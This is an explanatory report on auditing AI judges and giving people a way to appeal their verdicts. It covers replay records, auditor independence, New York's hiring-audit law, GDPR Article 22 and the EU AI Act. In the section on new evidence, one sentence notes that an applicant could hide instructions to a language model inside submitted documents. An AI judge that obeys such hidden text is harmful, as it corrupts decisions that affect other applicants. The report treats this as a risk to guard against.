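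The auditor has to choose the groups before looking at the results, because in a test of 40 groups, about two will look unusually bad by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. A random draw also includes too few cases from small groups, so these need larger samples. If the auditor checks 30 good projects from cooperatives and finds no wrongful rejections, the true rate could still be almost 10 per cent.

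Testing a judge on different types of case is as important as testing it on different types of people. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of Norman's 21 judges on the chatbot comparisons, where the reference was people's preference, but twentieth on a set with objectively correct answers. A registry that tested it only on questions of style would not have learned that it was one of the worst judges for questions of fact. An auditor for a carbon registry might test the judge separately on forests and solar parks, scanned and digital documents, and English and translated files.

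### Records that allow a replay

An auditor who wants to examine a particular verdict needs to run it again. That requires the operator to save, at the time of the decision, everything that shaped it.

| Record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and date | Whether two applicants had the same judge |
| Full prompt, including the rule | Whether the judge applied the published standard |
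| Evidence as the model received it, in order | Missing exhibits, misread tables and hidden text |
| Settings, and the software that extracts the verdict | Whether the system recorded the verdict the model gave |
| Complete output | Whether the stated reasons support the verdict |
| Human changes, with the name and time | Whether the person who signed changed anything |

It is easy to lose track of which model version made a judgment, because providers let customers request the "latest" version under a name that stays the same when the model changes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that its main runs of Jev used such a name and did not record which version answered. A separate test on the same day did record it, and all 2,250 requests went to one version. The main runs probably used that version too, but a rejected applicant deserves stronger evidence of which version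 judged the application.

The registry should keep a copy of any web page used as evidence, as well as its address, because the page may change after the judge reads it. It should also record what its software does when the model's reply contains no clear verdict. This happened in only 4 of Yorke's 17,000 requests, but a system that treats an unreadable reply as a rejection would have rejected four people for no reason.

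Even with complete records, replaying a case may not give the same result. On Yorke's figures, a single replay of a close case could easily differ from the original, which would not prove that anyone had tampered with the record. Twenty replays give a better idea of how typical the original result was. If the judge rejects the project in 19 of them, the original rejection was typical, but if it rejects the project in only 11, it was almost as likely to approve the project as to reject it.

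When a provider withdraws a model, auditors can no longer replay its decisions. They can still check the records to see whether the judge received the right rule and the whole file, whether its reasons fit its verdict, and what the human reviewer changed. But they can't find out how often the same file would have passed or whether changing one fact would have changed the verdict, and they can't test the judge for a bias that researchers discover later. They can't substitute a newer model, because its verdict on the same file shows only what that model would decide.

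A provider can also change a hosted model unannounced, as Norman and colleagues warn, so an auditor may unknowingly test a different judge. An operator can reduce both risks by storing its own copy of an open model. Proposals to lock in a prediction market's judge in advance would also require this. Otherwise, the operator should run the stability tests while the model is available and keep the results for as long as people can challenge the verdicts. It can also rerun a fixed set of cases every week to detect unannounced changes.

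### Who audits, who pays and what they see

The auditor should have no stake in the result and should have had no part in building the system. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires audits of automated hiring tools, sets a similar standard. According to Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring*, the auditor may not have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and may not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. However, the city does not approve or list auditors, and the employer hires its own, so the doubts about auditor independence in the Delve case apply here too. A regulator could instead choose and pay the auditors, as Isometric does for carbon projects, and charge operators a fee.

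How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor can measure errors by submitting test cases and seeing the verdicts, as long as the operator can't tell the test cases from real ones. To find out why errors occur, the auditor also needs the prompts, the evidence and the records of human changes. None of this requires the model's internal parameters, which the provider usually keeps secret and the operator may never have seen. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) criticises the New York rules for not specifying how an auditor gets access, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it, or whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision it feeds into.

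Some secrecy is reasonable. If a registry published its full prompt, dishonest developers could use it to practise getting claims past the judge. If it published the test cases, the vendor could tune the judge to pass them. Applicants' files may also contain personal or commercial information. The auditor can see all of this under a duty of confidentiality, and can release old test cases after replacing them. The public report should still give the four error counts, the size of the sample and how the auditor drew it, the model version, the dates, and who paid for the audit. Abiri also recommends that operators publish a stable log of changes to their rules, which would let readers tell whether an earlier audit still describes the current judge.

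### What New York's audit law achieved

New York City's law on automated hiring tools offers the best evidence so far on whether compulsory audits work. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools to screen applicants have had to commission a yearly audit and publish a summary. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40/50, or 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

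Few employers published anything. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the first six months. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 by November 2024, in 44 reports. These covered about 2 per cent of the 500 largest US companies. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it. Outsiders can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one to which it doesn't apply, and *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this problem.

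The published audits were often weak. Some used invented applicants, which the law allows when real data are scarce, but took their scores from a random-number generator, so the results showed nothing about the tool. In 83 per cent of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose the tool selected 40 of 100 known women, and another 50 applicants gave no sex. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 27 to 60 per cent, depending on how many of those 50 the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how much data was missing and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

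Employers often overwrote an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Many audits also gave no version number for the tool, so a reader could not tell whether a better result meant the tool had improved. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that the city require version numbers, keep every audit in one public place and forbid employers to overwrite old audits.

A deeper limit of the law's measure is that it compares selection rates but doesn't test whether the tool chose the right people, so a tool that picked applicants at random would do well on it. This kind of audit can reveal unequal treatment, but it can't count wrongful rejections because it has no reference verdicts.

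Enforcement was weak as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review published in December 2025 by the State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor. The city's consumer and worker protection agency had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors examined the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the agency. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites research concluding that the law secured compliance with procedure and left remedies to other mechanisms.

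The agency has since gained more capacity. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the agency announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists in September 2026, with an initial budget of $4 million. In October the agency proposed a rule to stop firms from escaping liability under the city's consumer-protection laws by blaming the technology they used. The new division could repeat the Comptroller's check on every published hiring audit, but the check would cover only what employers had chosen to publish.

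## How to appeal an AI judgement

An audit can find that an AI judge wrongly rejects one good project in twenty, but reversing any of those rejections requires someone to appeal to a person who can change the verdict. Suppose a farming cooperative asks a carbon registry to certify its tree planting, and the registry's AI judge rejects the project because it misreads a scanned land title. The cooperative needs to be told of the verdict and shown the reasons and evidence for it. It also needs the time and the right to object, the verdict put on hold during the appeal, a reviewer free to decide the case afresh, and a remedy. Other applicants need the registry to correct the same mistake in their cases.

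### Notice, reasons and evidence

To appeal, the cooperative first has to know about the rejection and the AI's part in it. Many of the people MiDAS accused in Michigan couldn't appeal because they didn't know about the verdict. If the cooperative doesn't know an AI was involved, it won't think to ask for the prompt or the text the model received.

Governments have been inconsistent about this kind of notice. Gaikwad and colleagues describe a 2024 US federal memorandum that required agencies to provide notice, an opt-out, human review and appeal. Its April 2025 replacement kept appeal and human oversight but removed notice and the opt-out. They also distinguish an agency's duty from a right that a person can invoke. North Carolina's framework directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right, so a person the agency fails to notify cannot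 use it to demand notice.

The reasons should name the requirement the project failed, and the registry should supply the text the model extracted from the evidence. If the cooperative hears only that it has "no valid land title", it may send the same scan again and get the same result. The extracted text would show the cooperative that the model had misread a date.

Operators often resist disclosure. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) reports that Idaho claimed the formula behind its Medicaid care budgets was a trade secret. The people whose care the state had cut then argued that they had no meaningful chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a settlement requiring a new tool and better appeals.

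### Time, standing and suspension

The time limit for an appeal should start when the person receives the reasons, and it should allow enough time to gather evidence. Polymarket's two-hour window may suit traders who watch a market all day, but a cooperative could need weeks to get a certified copy of a land title. If only the applicant has standing (the right to bring a challenge), nobody else can challenge a certificate that the registry should have refused.

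Suspension stops a verdict from taking effect until the review ends. Without it, a person can win the appeal after the damage is done. In Arkansas, an algorithm sharply cut the home-care hours of nearly half the people who received them. The state later paid damages, but that couldn't give people the care they had already missed.

Whether an AI judgement is suspended during an appeal should depend on which mistake is easier to undo, suspending a correct judgement or enforcing a wrong one. A benefit that someone already receives should normally continue during the appeal. Issuing a provisional carbon certificate is riskier because buyers may rely on it, so the registry could instead hold the applicant's place in the queue and decide the appeal quickly. If an outsider challenges an existing certificate, the registry could stop issuing new credits, but only after seeing some evidence, so that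 a competitor can't halt a good project just by filing a challenge.

### A fresh decision and a remedy

The reviewer must be able to read the original documents, accept new ones and replace the verdict. A reviewer who checks only whether the AI followed its instructions would uphold the cooperative's rejection, since the model did apply the rule to the text it had extracted. The reviewer should also form a view before reading the AI's reasons. Abiri adds that the review should be impartial, with published timelines and access to the information reviewers need. A second AI model is a poor substitute for a human reviewer because models often share errors, as Kota's three models did on 114 market questions.

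If the cooperative wins, it should get the certificate and a refund of its fees, and perhaps payment for the credits it could not sell in the meantime. If the reviewer can only recommend these remedies, the registry can refuse them. Even a binding decision needs a deadline and someone to enforce it. In March 2025, more than seven years after the Idaho settlement, a court found the state's health department in contempt because of delays and appointed a special master to oversee compliance. The department had still not finished in 2026.

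Finally, the registry should search its records for other projects whose scanned titles the model misread, and reopen them without waiting for appeals. If it corrects only the cooperative's case, the others stay rejected. Arkansas officials made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting a wider audit of the algorithm. Handling errors case by case is cheaper for the operator, but it forces each affected person to contest the same error separately.

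### The errors that appeals miss

In the audit example, the AI judge rejected 45 good projects and certified 20 bad ones out of 1,000. The developers of the bad projects are content with their certificates and don't appeal. If one in ten of the wrongly rejected developers appeals and every appeal succeeds, the registry would learn of four or five of its 65 mistakes, or about 7 per cent.

Making appeals easier would help only with wrongful rejections. If every rejected developer appealed and the reviewers were always right, the appeals would uncover all 45 wrongful rejections but none of the false certificates. A registry that judged itself by how many of its decisions were reversed on appeal would also have a reason to lower its standards, because it could eliminate reversals by certifying all 1,000 projects, including the 100 bad ones.

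Appeals also distort the picture of who is harmed by errors. Small cooperatives accounted for 27 of the 45 wrongful rejections in that example. If one in 20 of them appealed, compared with one in five of the other developers, appeals would reveal one or two errors against cooperatives and three or four against everyone else. The registry might conclude that its judge treats cooperatives well. But if the model had misread scanned titles in all 27 cases, one successful appeal could lead the registry to correct the other 26, provided it looked for them.

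In arbitration and prediction markets, a wrong judgement in either direction loses somebody money and gives them a reason to object. In certification, the people who lose from a false approval are usually outside the process, so they need the right to appeal too. For carbon credits, they include buyers, people who live near the project, and developers whose genuine credits compete with false ones.

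Some buyers would rather not know that their credits are worthless, so environmental groups and regulators should also be able to challenge a certificate on the public's behalf. They would need a public list of approvals, with the reasons for each and as much of the evidence as confidentiality allows. To discourage nuisance complaints, the registry could require a challenger to identify a specific fault, such as a satellite image of bare ground where the file describes trees.

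### Why explanations support only weak challenges

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that an explanation of a model's output rarely gives a person enough to overturn it. The paper considers models that estimate a probability from a fixed list of facts, such as the chance that someone will repay a loan. The lender approves applicants whose estimated probability is above a threshold.

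A rejected applicant can respond in two ways. Recourse means accepting the decision and changing the facts, for instance by paying off a debt. Contesting means arguing that the decision was wrong. Research on explanations has mostly served recourse. For contesting, Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels, from weakest to strongest:

| Level | What the applicant can show | Evidence that can support it |
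|---|---|---|
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for this applicant or a similar one | An explanation of which facts raise or lower the probability |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides this case or a similar one wrongly | The smallest change that would reverse the decision, or a set of facts that settles it |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is wrong given the kinds of facts the model uses | Incorrect data, or disagreement between equally good models |
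| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about what matters, such as whether the applicant would repay | Important evidence that the model did not consider |

For example, a lender might explain to a woman who earns €2,000 a month that the model would have approved her loan if she earned €2,010. If two people this similar deserve the same answer, the model is wrong in one of the two cases. But it could be wrong to approve the loan at €2,010, in which case it was right to refuse her.

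Another kind of explanation estimates how each fact changes the model's probability for people like her. It might show that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, which seems absurd. In that case, the model's probabilities are probably wrong for some cases like hers, but correcting them might still leave her below the threshold.

Both arguments also depend on her intuition being right, and sometimes it isn't. A lender can reasonably refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

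The argument is sound, but it sets a high standard. Even when a strange explanation doesn't justify reversing a decision, it can be a good reason for a person to review the case. The argument matters most when an operator offers an explanation instead of a review. It applies especially to language models, whose written reasons may not describe what produced the verdict.

### Evidence that can overturn a verdict

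Incorrect data are one of the clearest grounds for reversing an AI judgement. If a lender attributed a namesake's debts to a loan applicant, and its model approves her once someone enters the right figures, the lender has to change the decision or admit that it doesn't trust its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data about them and test the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. The limit is sensible because unlimited tests would also let dishonest applicants learn which false inputs get approved.

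Evidence that the model never considered can support an even stronger challenge. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes and a version history. The software may be unable to use them, so a person has to weigh them. A language model could read the documents, but the student could hide instructions to the model in them.

The third kind of evidence is disagreement between models. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different answers about individuals. Suppose ten such models assess the same loan applicant, and three approve her while seven refuse. Whichever answer is right, at least three of the ten are wrong about her. If the lender picked its model at random from the ten, it had at least a 30 per cent chance of picking one that would misjudge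 her.

That is a good reason to send her case to a person, but a wrong debt figure would be a stronger one. The seven refusals may all be correct, and the 30 per cent describes the lender's choice of model, not the chance that this refusal is wrong. Even if all the models agreed, the decision could still be wrong, since they may all have learned the same mistake.

Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the operator wants to make correct decisions by its own standards. They leave open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate when the operator's and applicant's interests conflict.

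### What happened in 43 disputes

The 43 disputes that Pi and colleagues examined show that operators often fight back. The cases came from a database of AI incidents, earlier research and the news. Only about a third concern systems that assess people or decide what they receive, such as tools for grading students or allocating benefits. The others involve subjects such as facial recognition, chatbots, copyright and a protest against a data centre.

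By a count of the entries in their case table, public-interest groups took part in 31 disputes, affected individuals in 26, unions, employees and professional groups in 14, and regulators or other oversight bodies in 12. Affected individuals were the only challengers in two disputes. In one, an Air Canada passenger won compensation for a chatbot's bad advice, although the airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The other, over voice data collected at McDonald's drive-throughs, was dismissed.

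| Institution's response | Disputes |
|---|---|
| Defended the system as the right choice | 20 |
| Withheld information | 16 |
| Denied responsibility | 15 |
| Denied or played down the harm | 15 |
| Tried to restrict who could challenge it, or where | 9 |

In a few cases, institutions made limited concessions or delayed. Many of these responses remove something an appeal needs. Secrecy deprives people of evidence, a narrow reading of who may sue deprives them of standing, delay weakens the remedy, and denying responsibility leaves them with no one to appeal to. Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants, argued that it only provided a tool and that employers made the decisions, but the court rejected this argument.

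Institutions abandoned or repaired the system in 21 disputes and changed wider policies or practices in 15. Individuals received compensation or recovered what they had lost in at most seven. One of those, about unpaid wages at McDonald's, is doubtful because the case summary describes the proceedings as still under way. Six disputes produced little or no change, although two were continuing.

Public pressure therefore seems better at stopping a system than at compensating the people it has already harmed. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented disputes, so the figures are not success rates for ordinary appeals. Someone who loses an appeal against a benefit decision is unlikely to appear in the news. Some of the disputes also had no individual victims to compensate.

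The fastest changes came when the harm was obvious, the responsible institution was clear and a replacement was available. In August 2020, an algorithm downgraded nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades, which British universities use to select students. After protests and legal threats, the government switched to teachers' assessments within days. Idaho had no replacement ready, and that dispute has lasted 14 years.

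### Rights under EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to a general right of appeal against AI judgements. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them if a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the operator must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In the third, the authorising law must provide suitable safeguards. These rights belong to individuals, so a company that develops carbon projects could not use them to challenge a registry.

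Operators can try to avoid Article 22 by having a person take the final step. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made their own decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in December 2023. As the National Law Review explains, a score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, stresses that the court based its ruling on the fact that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

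The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, but its reasoning could also apply when a person signs off on an AI's draft. If a reviewer approves nearly every draft, a court might treat the draft as the decision. Records of how often reviewers change drafts would then help to show whether they share in the decision, and so whether Article 22 applies.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with explanations of automated decisions. A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information it supplied even suggested she was creditworthy.

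The CJEU ruled that the operator must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a list of every step is not enough. If the operator claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), national law may not set a general rule denying access merely because it would compromise a trade secret.

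The court suggested that an operator could tell people how different data would have changed the result. This is useful for recourse, but Freiesleben and colleagues consider such explanations weak grounds for a challenge. The separate right to see one's own data and check its accuracy is more powerful because it can expose an error whose correction reverses the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably also entitles people to submit new evidence, test alternative inputs and learn how much the results of equally good models differ. The right to submit new evidence is the most secure of these, since Article 22 expressly lets people give their view. Courts would have to read the right to an explanation very broadly to require operators to disclose how much models differ.

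Article 22 still falls short of a full appeal. The person who intervenes may work for the operator, and the article does not suspend the decision or make the operator reopen similar cases. Enforcement can also be slow. The woman in the Austrian case won a ruling in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law. More than five years later, the CJEU was still clarifying what the company had to tell her.

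### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act classifies some systems used in courts as high-risk, including those that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The same classification covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, and the Act's preamble explains that this applies when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. A system that drafts awards, like the AAA's, would therefore probably count as high-risk if parties used it in the EU. The preamble also states that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision.

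Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an operator bases a decision on most kinds of stand-alone high-risk system. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The operator must then explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human played a real part in making, but it doesn't give people a right to a new decision.

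The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in courts. High-risk AI built into products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies. The postponed duties include record-keeping and human oversight, so for now the Act does not require some of the records an appeal would depend on.

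The delay also makes Article 86 harder to use. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems, so an operator could argue that the right has no effect until the high-risk rules apply. Until a court or the legislature settles this, someone with a complaint would be safer relying on the GDPR where it covers their case.

### Do appeals cancel the savings?

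Operators use AI judges largely because people are slow and expensive, so they may object that full appeals would bring the cost back. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals could require lenders to train several models, expose commercial secrets and respond to much new evidence. They reply that the right to contest could otherwise become meaningless, and that an operator that cannot support appeals should perhaps not automate the decision.

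The time appeals take depends mainly on how many verdicts people review. At seven hours a project, about the middle of Regen Network's range, reviewing 1,000 projects by hand would take 7,000 hours. If all 125 rejected developers in the audit example appealed, the reviews would take 875 hours, one-eighth as long. If one in ten of them appealed, the reviews would take under 90 hours.

The objection is stronger when the stakes are small. A seven-hour review at €50 an hour would cost €350, as much as 35 months of the Austrian woman's phone contract. The operator could start with a short check of the data, which would settle the simplest mistakes in minutes, and do full reviews only for cases still in dispute. An appeal over a benefit that someone lives on deserves a full review even if the review costs more than a month's payment.

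Escalation reduces the number of appeals by sending doubtful cases to people before the verdict. If the registry escalated 100 borderline projects that included 25 of the wrongful rejections and 10 of the false certificates, it could prevent up to 35 errors with 700 hours of work.

Random sampling can find false certificates that nobody challenges. Checking 200 of the registry's 875 certificates would take 1,400 hours and find four or five false ones. Appeals would reveal about as many errors if one in ten wrongly rejected developers appealed. Even with this check and a full review of every rejection, people would do only about a third of the original work. The sample would be most useful if the registry then searched for other certificates with the same faults.

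If operators had to pay the costs of appeals they lost, people with little money could afford to appeal. The registry would cover the cooperative's costs if the reviewer reversed the verdict, and the cooperative would pay nothing for an honest appeal that failed. The organisation best able to prevent mistakes would then pay for them. But if the registry paid only for wrongful rejections, it could save money by approving more bad projects, so it should also pay for every false certificate that sampling finds. Its published figures should count cases settled privately before a ruling as reversals, because otherwise it could hide its errors by paying the people who complain.
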